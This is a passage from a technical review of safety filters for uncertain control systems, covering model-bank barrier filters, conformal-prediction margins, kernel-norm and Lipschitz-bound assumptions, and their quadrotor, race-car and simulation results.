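| Look-back, η = 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 42.6 |
| Look-back, η = 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.6 |
| High-order robust adaptive | 88% | 100% | 88% | 395.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 69% | 92% | 62% | 61.1 |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% | 73.4 |
| Fixed robust | 100% | 0% | 0% | n/a |
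| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% | n/a |

Intervention is the total squared difference between the desired and applied actions, averaged over the 13 starts from which every filter succeeded, excluding filters that never succeeded from any start. The high-order robust adaptive filter, based on the method of Cohen and Belta, stayed far from the obstacles and intervened about nine times as much as the look-back filter. The fixed robust filter was safe only because it flew out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never returned.

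The results are impressive, but the comparison favours the look-back method. The other three methods, all adaptive, represented the mismatch as an added force and did not model the payload's effect on control, so the apparent force changed with every action, like the inflow in the tank with the weak pump. The payload seems to have mattered a great deal. In a separate test, a bank of five models that left it out had persistently high prediction errors. Expanding the bank to 25 models to include the payload reduced the errors, and adding further parameters helped little as long as the window was at least 5 steps.

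Every collision by the competing adaptive methods also occurred after the solver failed near an obstacle and the program applied the unfiltered command. A better fallback might have prevented some of these collisions. The experiment therefore compares complete designs on one task and can't show that choosing from a bank is generally better than estimating a force.

No value in the bank matched the true payload, drag or sideways wind, so the 100% success at η = 0 is an empirical result that the theorem may not cover. Raising η from 0 to 0.05 did increase the median closest distance to an obstacle, from 16.7 cm to 26.7 cm, over the original course and randomly altered ones.

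### A small quadrotor and a race car

On a real Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor, the bank contained 250,000 combinations of horizontal forces, and the filter ran 50 times a second with a window of three steps. The quadrotor flew past an obstacle while a fan blew it towards the obstacle. With the look-back filter, it never violated the barrier in eight flights, but with a fixed model in the same filter, it did so in six of eight. AL-Sunni and colleagues then hung a swinging weight from the quadrotor and cut the rope in flight.

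A grid this fine is possible because there are only two unknown parameters. With ten values for each parameter, five parameters need 100,000 models and eight need 100 million. Updating 78,125 models took 6.9 ms on a laptop processor.

The race car, a small-scale F1TENTH vehicle, used a bank of 10,000 combinations of tyre stiffness and friction. These constants enter the tyre equations nonlinearly, so the adaptive methods for known equations with unknown constants do not apply. The controller used the selected model to plan 20 steps ahead under barrier constraints. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. With a fixed model in the same controller, it left the track and crashed on both types of tyre. All the hardware tests used η = 0, and their only baseline was a fixed model. The car kept the same tyres throughout each run, so the controller had to identify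 an unfamiliar grip but did not have to handle a sudden change of tyres.

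## Accepting a bounded failure rate instead of certainty

Every error bound so far has depended on something the engineer supplies in advance, such as a range for the constants, a kernel norm, a Lipschitz bound or a bank of models. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the early 2000s, needs none of these. It uses the recent errors of any model, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, to compute an interval that contains the next true value with a stated probability. The engineer can measure these errors even when there is no way to justify a value for the kernel norm.

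In exchange, the engineer accepts that the interval will sometimes miss.

### A margin from ten errors

Split conformal prediction holds some measurements out of training and records the model's error on each as a score. If there are n scores and the engineer tolerates a miss rate of δ, the margin e is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − δ)(n + 1) rounded up.

Suppose the tank's model has made ten errors in predicting the inflow, in order of size: 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.20. For δ = 0.2, k is 8.8 rounded up to 9, so e is the ninth error, 0.12. At a level of 0.8 with a predicted inflow of 0.3, the filter requires u ≤ −0.22.

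The proof ranks the errors by size. If the next error comes from the same source as the first ten, it is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is among the nine smallest is 9/11, or about 82%. This holds for any error distribution and any model, although a poor model results in a wide margin.

Higher coverage requires more scores. For δ = 0.1, the margin is the largest of the ten scores, 0.20. For δ = 0.05, k is 11, which exceeds the number of scores, so the margin is infinite. A target of 99% requires at least 99 scores. The 82% is an average over all the sets of ten scores the controller might collect. The true coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

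### Why a control loop breaks the ranking

The ranking argument assumes that the scores and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but the errors in a control loop usually don't. Successive errors resemble each other because the state has barely moved, and the dynamics may drift. The margin also affects the errors, because a larger margin makes the filter drain the tank harder. Scores collected with the pump off contain no information about how the pump behaves at full power.

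*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding a conformal margin makes a safe system fail every time. The safe states are those with x ≥ 0, and each run starts between 0 and 1. The model is dx/dt = u, but the true dynamics are dx/dt = −(1 + x)u. During calibration the controller always applies u = −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. For δ = 0.1 and runs of two time units, the resulting margin is 1.34. With α(h) = 0.5h, the filter then requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x. Under this positive action, the model's error exceeds the margin from the start, and x falls below zero in every run.

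The example is extreme, because the model has the sign of the action's effect wrong. But the calibration runs met every statistical condition, so conformal prediction did not detect the error.

### Giving recent errors more weight

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a guarantee that survives without exchangeability. Each score gets a weight that the engineer fixes beforehand, typically ρ raised to the power of the score's age, with ρ a little below 1. The margin is the smallest score such that it and all smaller scores carry a share 1 − δ of the total weight. That total includes a weight of 1 for the error still to come, which the method treats as infinite. Then

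coverage ≥ 1 − δ − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the ith score's share of the total weight. The term dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes if the ith error and the new one trade places. It is 0 for exchangeable data and never more than 1.

Barber and colleagues bound the subtracted sum for independent data. If the distribution drifts by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 2 percentage points for ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. If the distribution jumped k steps ago and has been constant since, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99 and a target of 90%, the bound guarantees no coverage for the first ten steps after a jump, 53% after 100 steps and 80% after 230.

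A smaller ρ shortens this period but limits the coverage the engineer can ask for. With ρ = 0.99, the weights of all past scores sum to less than 99, while the next error has a weight of 1, so any target of 99% or more gives an infinite margin however long the system runs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) adds that coverage varies more when a few scores carry most of the weight.

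In a simulation with two abrupt changes in 2,000 time steps and a target coverage of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered an average of 83.5% of the values over the whole period, with steep drops after each change. The weighted version averaged 88.4%, and 90.6% when the prediction model also gave more weight to recent data.

### Correcting the margin after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no attempt to limit the drift. Their method replaces δ by a working miss rate δₜ and corrects it after each prediction:

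δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − errₜ)

Here γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers δₜ, which widens the next interval, and a success narrows it slightly. If δₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so δₜ never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1. The corrections therefore nearly cancel over time, and after T steps the share of misses differs from δ by at most

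(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ)/(γT)

This holds for every sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. With δ = δ₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, the number of misses exceeds 10% of the steps by at most 181, however long the run lasts.

Forward invariance is a much stronger property than average coverage because it must hold at every moment. The misses may all come just after a change, when they do the most harm. One version of the method adjusts the margin itself, adding 0.009 after a miss and subtracting 0.001 after a success. In one example, the tank's controller runs 100 times per time unit, the margin stands at 0.02 and the level has settled at 0.98. Someone opens a valve that adds 0.3 to the inflow, and the model takes 32 steps to learn the new value, all of them misses. The margin climbs to 0.308, but the level passes 1 after about eight steps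 and peaks near 1.02. The next 288 steps are successes, which bring the margin back to 0.02 and coverage over the 320 steps to exactly 90%.

Tight control of the average miss rate reduces accuracy at individual steps even when the data distribution doesn't change. Over a million steps with δ = 0.1, the number of misses of a perfectly calibrated method has a standard deviation of 300. A method that allows an excess of only 181 misses has to widen and narrow its intervals to cancel out this chance variation. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove how tight the limit must be before accuracy is lost. If the average may deviate from its target by an amount proportional to 1/√T or more, a method can satisfy that limit on all data and still match the step-by-step accuracy of split conformal prediction on independent data, up to a constant factor. Under any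 limit that shrinks faster, as the limit of Gibbs and Candès does, some of that accuracy is lost.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds how well an improved version tracks the best working miss rate, but turning that into a bound on coverage over short periods requires a further Lipschitz assumption.

The usefulness of the average guarantee also depends on the action that follows a warning. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the method to decide when a learned backup policy should take over from the main controller. The average error rate stays below δ plus a term that shrinks to zero over time, but the method does not certify that the backup policy is safe.

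### Neural Barriers

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) build a complete barrier filter around weighted conformal prediction. Its three processes run in parallel at different speeds.

- Twice a second, a newly trained neural network replaces the previous estimate of the residual.
- Ten times a second, the conformal method recomputes the margin from the current network's errors on data that arrived after its training.
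- A hundred times a second, the filter solves its quadratic program with the latest network and margin.

Slow training therefore never delays an action. But the filter always relies on a network trained on older data, and the margin has to make up for the difference.

To train the network, the program integrates the combined model forward in time and compares the predicted states with the measured ones, so it needs no measured rates of change. The filter, however, needs a bound on the error in the residual, which is a rate of change. A small error in the predicted state does not imply a small error in the residual, because a strong force that keeps reversing can leave the state almost where the model expected it. Theorem 2 of the paper excludes this with four Lipschitz constants. If the predicted state is within q of the true one with a probability of at least 1 − δ/2, then with a probability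 of at least 1 − δ

‖d̂(x) − d(x)‖ ≤ (L_t l_t + L_h l_h)/2 + (L_h + 2)q

L_t and L_h are the Lipschitz constants of the true residual d and the learned residual d̂, and l_t and l_h bound how fast the true and predicted states move. The engineer can limit L_h through the network's design and estimate the two speeds from experiments. But L_t is a Lipschitz bound on the unknown dynamics, which the error cones also required. So although conformal prediction of states needs no regularity assumption, converting the result to dynamics does.

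The formula can also understate the error when q is measured over a short sampling interval. Suppose the tank's inflow is 0.6 and the network predicts 0.3, both at every level. Both functions are constant, so L_t and L_h are zero. After a step of 0.01 time units, the predicted level is wrong by 0.003. With q = 0.003, the formula limits the error in the inflow to 0.006, but the actual error is 0.3. The proof compares predicted and true states at two moments a full time unit apart, but the scores Pan and colleagues use in it measure predictions over only one sampling interval. The bound is valid only if q also covers predictions a full time unit ahead.

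Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, derive a similar conversion that keeps track of the duration. If the accumulated effect of the error over a horizon T is at most q, and the error changes over time at a rate of at most L_d, the error itself is at most

q/T + L_d T/2

when q is at least L_d T²/2, and at most √(2L_d q) otherwise. In the tank, with T = 0.01 and L_d = 0, this gives the correct figure of 0.3. It too needs a Lipschitz constant that the engineer must know.

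Another gap concerns drift. Pan and colleagues allow the residual to change over time. They cite Barber and colleagues for the weighted method but state its coverage as 1 − δ, omitting the term that the cited theorem subtracts. Discarding old scores whenever a new network arrives probably keeps that term small, though not zero, under slow drift. After a sudden gust, the term could be large enough to leave no guarantee.

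### The simulations and the flights

In the simulations, a robot tried to follow a circle of radius 2 metres that lay entirely inside a spherical obstacle of radius 3 metres, so the filter had to intervene constantly. An unknown force pulled the robot towards the obstacle's centre, pushed it away or alternated between the two. A second set of runs had several obstacles. Pan and colleagues set the coverage target at only 0.6 per step because a higher target made the robot too cautious at the start.

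With margins from finite differences (the change in state divided by the elapsed time, minus the model's prediction), the online version covered the true residual 57% to 67% of the time, and less often during roughly the first ten seconds. Yet the robot never entered an obstacle in ten trials of each setup. A miss does not necessarily cause a collision, because the filter guards against the worst direction of error and many actual errors point in harmless directions. This record could not have been predicted from coverage alone. If misses were independent and each step had a 60% chance of being covered, the chance of covering ten steps in a row would be 0.6%.

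With the alternating force and one obstacle, the online version kept an average distance of 0.36 metres from the obstacle's surface, while a robust filter with no learned residual averaged 1.59 metres. With Cohen and Belta's robust adaptive filter, the system was inside the obstacle 42.5% of the time, even after tuning, because the coefficient the filter treats as constant kept changing. When Pan and colleagues used the margin from Theorem 2 instead, the online version's average distance rose to 2.62 metres, more than with the robust filter.

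The physical tests used a 38-gram Crazyflie quadrotor that flew a figure of eight near two obstacles while three fans blew at 7.6 m/s. The quadrotor had to stay at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. The coverage target was 0.9. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Filter | Time with h below zero | Lowest h | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.06% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
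| Robust adaptive, force proportional to position | 53.14% | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Robust adaptive, constant force | 53.01% | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Neural Barrier, online after 500 samples | 1.43% | −0.23 | 0.18 |
| Neural Barrier, online after 2,400 samples | 0.38% | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Neural Barrier, trained beforehand in one stage | 0.41% | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Neural Barrier, trained beforehand in two stages | 1.38% | −0.05 | 0.12 |

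The plotted flights last 150 seconds, so 1.43% is about 2 seconds. If h is the squared distance minus the squared limit, as in the simulations, a value of −0.23 means the quadrotor came about 12 cm too close. The learned filters did much better than the adaptive filters, whose equations could not represent a wind that blew in only part of the room. With the learned filters, the quadrotor flew 9 to 15 cm closer to the obstacles on average than with the robust filter, and it broke the limit for several times as long.

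A 90% target at each step allows brief violations, but they contradict the abstract's statement that the method "guarantees safety at all time". The flights also do not test Theorem 2, because Pan and colleagues computed the margin from finite differences of noisy measurements, which they smoothed with a Kalman filter. The margin's coverage therefore refers to those smoothed estimates, not the true force.

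### From one step to a whole run

Coverage of 99% per step does not by itself give a guarantee for a whole run, and the same is true of the per-step intervals of Dhiman and colleagues. A filter that runs 100 times a second takes 1,000 steps in ten seconds. If misses are independent, the probability of no misses in those steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Real misses tend to cluster, so the actual probability is higher.

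To guarantee a 99% chance of no misses over 1,000 steps, however misses at different steps depend on each other, the engineer has to reduce the miss rate per step to 0.00001. Split conformal prediction then needs at least 99,999 scores. Collecting them at 100 per second takes nearly 17 minutes, and the dynamics must not change in that time.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid the compounding by scoring whole runs. The score is the largest model error at any moment of a run, so a margin that covers the next score covers every moment of the next run. To deal with the feedback between margin and behaviour, their controller changes the margin only between runs and adds an allowance for the change:

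r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|

Here q is the conformal margin from runs with the old setting, and κ limits how much the largest error can grow when the margin changes. With an old margin of 0.3, q = 0.2 and κ = 0.2, the new margin is 0.217.

This gives a guarantee for a whole run, but κ depends on Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics, the model and the controller, and it grows exponentially with the length of the run. The proof that the margins settle near a fixed value requires κ to be below 1/3. For the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence for the particular data collected, a target of 90% requires at least 150 runs per update. The runs must also all come from the same dynamics, so the guarantee doesn't cover a car that meets ice halfway through a drive.

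Cherenson and Panagou's method bounds the disturbance over a whole planning horizon at a time, but it guarantees only the long-run average share of horizons in which the bound holds, and it assumes that a safe action always exists. In a simulated five-second quadcopter flight between obstacles, the bound covered the true disturbance 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%. When a disturbance observer supplied the bound instead, coverage was 50% and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. Without adaptation, coverage was 94.0%, but the margin was too wide for the quadcopter to pass through the gap. The flight lasted only about 100 control steps, too few for a long-run average to guarantee much.

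### Certificates on the probability of staying safe

Another approach builds the whole horizon into the barrier condition. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, define Ψ as the probability that the system stays safe for the next T steps, given the current state and an estimator's current belief about an unknown parameter. The filter then treats Ψ − (1 − ε) in the way an ordinary filter treats h, where ε is the tolerated risk:

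(E[Ψ_next] − Ψ)/Δt ≥ −a(Ψ − (1 − ε))

The left side is the expected rate of change of the safety probability, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. If Ψ starts above 1 − ε and every action meets the condition, the expected value of Ψ stays at or above 1 − ε at all later steps. The planning program needs to look only a few steps ahead, because Ψ already accounts for the longer horizon.

The guarantee depends on the estimator's belief. Suppose the tank's estimator assigns 95% probability to an inflow of 0.3 and 5% to an inflow of 0.6, and the controller keeps the level below 1 only in the first case. Ψ is then 0.95, which satisfies a target of 90%, but if the inflow is actually 0.6, the chance of staying safe is zero. The simulated application is lane keeping on roads with low and uncertain friction. A language model converts the user's instructions into a safe set, and it can also set the estimator's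 initial belief and update rule. A mistake in either would change the computed probability of staying safe, even though the road's friction would be the same.

### A budget of unsafe trials

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies a bounded failure rate to finding a system's best setting by trial and error. SAFEOPT, the established method for this problem, aims to try no unsafe settings, and its proof requires a known bound on the kernel norm of the safety function. The paper's alternative, SAFE-BOCP, uses the results of earlier trials to adjust its intervals and keeps the share of unsafe trials below a chosen level without any such bound. It needs at least one setting already known to be safe, and the chosen level can't be zero. If the safety measurements are noisy, the limit holds only with a chosen probability,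 and the engineer must know how likely large measurement errors are.

With an allowed failure rate of 5%, up to five of 100 trials may be unsafe. That may be acceptable when an engineer is tuning a wireless network, where a bad setting briefly degrades service, but a quadrotor flying near a wall could crash on the first unsafe trial.

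## Can the required bounds be known in advance?

The proofs for SAFEOPT and for barrier filters that use kernels or error cones assume that the engineer can supply a bound on the kernel norm or Lipschitz constant of an unknown function. Critics object that practitioners have no way to obtain this bound, and some of the papers described above support them. Gutierrez and Hoagg chose a norm bound of 100 without deriving it, and Jagtap and colleagues avoided using their own theorem partly because the norm was hard to compute.

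### The case against the kernel norm

Fiedler and colleagues made the most detailed case in their 2024 study of SAFEOPT, which tunes a controller by trial and error, starting from a setting already known to be safe. After each trial, SAFEOPT computes a lower bound on the performance of other settings, equal to the Gaussian-process mean minus β standard deviations, and extends it to neighbouring settings with a Lipschitz bound. It tries a setting only if this lower bound is above a safety threshold.

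The theorems that give β make two assumptions about the kernel, and critics object mainly to one of them. In their 2025 summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues say that assuming the unknown function belongs to the kernel's space is mostly harmless. The 2024 paper gives more reason for caution, because a wrong length scale can exclude the function from that space. The tank's constant inflow is another reason for caution, because the squared-exponential kernel excludes it at every length scale.

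Fiedler and colleagues object mainly to the numerical bound. They review many formulas for the norm. Some build it up from lower bounds, each computed from the function's values at finitely many points, so more data can raise the estimate but can't give an upper bound on the norm. Another treats the norm as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation. They know of no practical case in which anyone has used such a formula to derive an upper bound from realistic engineering knowledge.

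The energy formula also shows that an intuitive guess at the norm can be far off. Suppose the kernel is squared-exponential and the residual contains a long, regular ripple. If the wavelength shrinks from two length scales to one, the steepest slope doubles but the norm grows by a factor of about 1,600. A factor-of-two uncertainty in the wavelength therefore leaves the norm uncertain by about three orders of magnitude.

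### What a wrong number does

Programmers usually avoid the problem by replacing β with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SAFEOPT that used a value of β from the theorems.

To test the constant 2, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements between 0 and 1 and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the mean over the whole interval. This error bound failed for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882. This large spread means the bound almost never failed for many functions and nearly always failed for others, probably because the measurements covered only a quarter of the interval. Far from the data, the margin is 2, but a function with a norm of 10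 can reach 10.

They then ran SAFEOPT itself. On the function they highlight, the worst of 100, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. The average across functions was much lower. The table compares the constant 2, three norm bounds used with a newer, tighter formula for β, and a method that needs no norm. The true norm was 10, and every version received a valid Lipschitz bound.

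| Safety test based on | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz bound only | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With a norm bound of 2.5, the program was supposed to fail in at most 1% of runs. Its average failure rate across all 100 functions met that target, but for the worst function 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. The worst case matters more because the theorem's guarantee applies to each function separately, and an engineer usually has only one machine to tune.

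Overestimating the norm is safe but soon makes the method useless. Even with the correct norm, nearly a third of runs never started exploring, and doubling the bound raised that share to more than two thirds. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a guess of five times the true norm left no setting that the program could certify as safe.

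### What carries over to barrier functions

These are tests of safe optimisation, and none of them involves a barrier function. What carries over is one step of the argument, the inequality

|d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) at every x

SAFEOPT uses the error bound βσ to decide whether a setting is safe to try, and a barrier filter uses it to compute the margin e. Both take β from the same family of theorems, which require a bound on the unknown function's norm. If that norm bound is too small, βσ may be smaller than the actual error, and the proof of forward invariance no longer applies.

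The failure rates from the optimisation tests do not apply to safety filters. A filter needs the inequality to hold only along the system's path, often close to recent measurements, and a margin that is slightly too small may do no harm while h is well above zero. The optimisation tests counted even one unsafe trial as a failure. However, each optimisation run had only 20 trials, whereas a filter may rely on the inequality hundreds of times a second. Too much caution also has different consequences. A tuning program that can approve no new setting can keep the old one, but a moving car still needs a control input when the filter permits none.

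### Relying on a Lipschitz bound alone

The last row of the table is the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, or LoSBO. Suppose a trial of setting x gives a measured performance y, with noise of at most E. The program then approves another setting x′ if

y − E − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ the safety threshold

The left side is the lower edge of an error cone. A Gaussian process still determines which approved setting to try next, but a wrong kernel or β can now only slow the search. If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe.

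LoSBO had no unsafe runs and the best final performance. However, the researchers computed L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%. The other versions received the same L, so the test is fair evidence that dropping the norm bound can help, but it doesn't show that an engineer could supply L. Tokmak and colleagues object that L and the noise bound are both usually unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. LoSBO also lacks SAFEOPT's proof that the search will eventually find the best setting it can safely reach, though Fiedler and colleagues did not see it fail to do so in their experiments.

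A barrier filter could divide the work in the same way. Error cones would supply e, and a Gaussian process would help the planning program choose the desired action. A bad prediction from the Gaussian process would then reduce performance but not safety.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other methods still use the norm but try to learn it from data. The norm of the Gaussian-process mean tends to be too low an estimate, because the mean is a smooth curve through the data and the true function may be rougher between measurements. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) therefore generates thousands of random functions that fit the data and computes the norm of each. Its estimate must be at least the average of these norms plus an allowance for the finite number of functions. In three examples with a true norm of 1, this minimum was 5.71 with 5 measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with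 50.

PACSBO replaces the known norm with the assumption that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. According to the paper, some functions violate this assumption, especially those with a very large norm and few measurements.

The 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues sorts the random norms and uses one near the top as its estimate. It assumes that the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution, so the argument resembles the ranking of errors in conformal prediction. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for only two, although the chosen settings allowed a 10% failure rate. But the researchers built the test functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the assumption nearly held by construction, whereas real unknown dynamics, such as those of a tank's second pipe, are not drawn from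 that distribution.

They acknowledge that the assumption implies a "sampling oracle" and that the method is essentially Bayesian. Instead of guessing the norm directly, the engineer has to guess the number and size of the coefficients in the random functions. With 100 coefficients between −1 and 1, for example, PACSBO's random functions had norms of up to about 10. If the true norm is 50, that choice is as wrong as a direct guess of 10, at least until the data show the rougher behaviour.

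Even if the assumption holds, the settings in the 2025 paper give a safety probability of only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, because both the norm estimate and the error bound can fail. The method did better in tests. On a real pendulum, it tuned two controller gains over 30 trials, all of them safe. In simulations of several robots and vehicles, it also stayed safe where SAFEOPT with a small guessed norm often did not. These results show that a reasonable prior can work well, but they don't establish it as a bound.

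### When the length scale is wrong

A norm bound is defined only for a particular kernel, and engineers usually fit the kernel's length scale to the data. Suppose the tank's controller has exact inflow readings of 0.3 at levels 0.5 and 0.7. The standard deviation at a level of 0.95 is then 0.58 with a length scale of 0.3, but 0.08 with a length scale of 1. The usual fitting method picks the length scale that makes the data most probable. Because the two readings are equal, they are more probable with a length scale of 1 than with 0.3, and more probable still with a larger one. The method therefore produces a very narrow margin at the levels where the second pipe might open.

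In a test by Fiedler and colleagues, a length scale four times too long led SAFEOPT to try unsafe settings. It is unclear how often this happened because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% (943 of 10,000) for the worst function, whose rate should be at least as high as the average.

*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) widens the margin to allow for uncertainty about the length scales. The engineer first states a prior distribution over length scales. The data narrow it to a range that contains the true length scale with, say, 95% probability. The method uses the shortest length scale in that range to compute the standard deviation, and increases the multiplier to cover all the others.

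The new assumption is that the unknown function is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose length scale is itself drawn from the stated prior. Capone and colleagues say their approach has no direct counterpart for a fixed function with a bounded norm, and they count this as an argument for the Bayesian view. That argument seems weak for an engineer concerned with one particular machine.

The theoretical multiplier is also too large to use. It includes the term 2‖y‖/s, where ‖y‖ is the Euclidean norm of the measurements and s is the standard deviation of the noise. For 100 readings of 0.3 with s = 0.05, this term alone is 120. Capone and colleagues note that a smaller term may suffice if the predictions depend little on the length scale. In their experiments, they set the squared multiplier to 2, which keeps the more cautious standard deviation but gives up the theorem's guarantee.

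The results were still much better than with a single fitted length scale. On robot-arm data with 850 training points, 98% of the test values fell outside the ordinary margin. Averaging over many length scales reduced this to 76%, and the new method reduced it to 8%. On Boston house prices, however, the share outside the new method's margin rose from 19% with 50 training points to 35% with 450. In a simulated control task with ten training points, the new method kept a robot arm's tracking error within the desired limit, while the two other methods did not. The new method is a sensible way to avoid overconfidence, but an engineer could not rely on its margins as error bounds.

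### Samples that must themselves be safe

As with the water heater, data can refute a proposed value of L but never confirm it. Keslin (2026) proves in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that random samples can provide a lower confidence bound that converges to L, but a filter needs a number at least as large as L.

*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make L arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. This would happen in the tank if the second pipe opened gradually between levels 0.89 and 0.91. A randomly chosen level has a 2% chance of falling in that range, so it takes 149 random measurements to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. If the inflow depended on two variables and the steep patch were 0.02 wide in each, it would take about 7,500 measurements.

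*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case, in which the steepest slope occurs at a single point. With n uniform random samples in m dimensions, the probability of failing to get a good estimate is at most

3 exp(−nκδ^(2m−1))

where δ sets the required accuracy and κ is a constant that depends on m. Halving δ multiplies the number of samples by 2^(2m−1) for the same probability. That is a factor of 2 in one dimension and 2,048 in six.

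Noise makes L harder to estimate. The simplest estimate is the steepest slope between any two readings, but two readings of a constant inflow, taken 0.01 apart with errors of up to 0.05, can give a slope of 10. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove lower bounds on the number of samples needed, both with and without noise. They also propose an estimator based on least-squares regression, which converges to the true L under general assumptions about the noise and takes less computation than earlier methods that also converge. However, an engineer can't tell from convergence alone whether the current estimate is high enough, because convergence only describes the estimate as the data grow without limit.

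Many of these results also depend on where the samples come from. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) derives its guarantee for an estimated L from evaluations spread uniformly over the whole region. Tokmak and colleagues also used uniform samples to test their norm estimates on 200 functions. A controller that has to stay safe can't collect such data. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L when no violation is acceptable, because every measurement used for the estimate would already have to be safe.

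Performance may well also change more steeply in the unsafe region than in the safe one. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a constant a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the state slowly decays toward zero, while with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. Performance changes drastically between these two values, and data from the safe side alone give little indication of the change.

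They respond by estimating separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried, since the search never moves far in one step. A barrier filter could do the same with L, which has to hold only between the latest measurement and the states the system can reach before the next one. Steep stretches elsewhere would then no longer matter. But the difficulty returns at the edge of the explored region. At a level of 0.885, every measurement the tank's controller has taken suggests a slope of zero, but the pipe starts to open at 0.89.

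### Bounds that physics can supply

If data cannot provide the bound, it has to come from another source. Fiedler and colleagues suggest physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation for L. Simulation removes the sampling problem, because a simulated crash does no damage and the engineer can measure the dangerous states as densely as the computer allows. But the engineer is then measuring the simulator's L. If the simulator's designer did not know about the second pipe, that L is as wrong as an estimate from measurements below 0.89.

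Physical knowledge is most reliable for constants and for the sizes of forces. A van's mass lies between its empty weight and its weight with the maximum load. Dry friction cannot exceed the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together, so a range for the coefficient gives a limit on the force. The maximum flow on a pump's data sheet, together with a limit on the inflow, determines how fast the level can change, and so how far it can get from the last measurement. The methods for known equations with unknown constants mainly need numbers of this kind, which is a strong practical reason to use these methods wherever the equations are right.

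Physics can also give L when the form of the equation is known. A car's resistance f₀ + f₁v + f₂v² changes by at most f₁ + 2f₂v_max for each extra metre per second at speeds up to v_max, so ranges for the coefficients give a Lipschitz bound. Without an equation, a bound on the size of a force doesn't limit how steeply the force can vary. In the usual textbook model, dry friction has a maximum but reverses abruptly when the direction of sliding reverses, so it has no finite L. Similarly, an engineer can bound a car's grip on asphalt and on ice without knowing where the ice begins or how abruptly the grip changes there.

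A bound on the residual's size is enough for a fixed worst-case margin. To shrink that margin at states where there are no measurements yet, a filter also needs a limit on how the residual varies. For unfamiliar surfaces, contact forces or gusts of wind, an engineer often has only their own judgement to set that limit. A cautious L is tolerable when measurements are frequent, as the tank example showed. Users can't fall back on a cautious value for the kernel norm because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, they can't judge which values would be cautious.

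## Is there always a safe action while the model is still poor?

A correct error bound guarantees that every action the filter permits is safe, but the filter may not permit any. Suppose the tank's pump can drain at a rate of at most 1, so u must be at least −1. The controller has just started, with an estimated inflow of 0.3 and an error bound of 1.5. At a level of 0.8, the barrier condition requires

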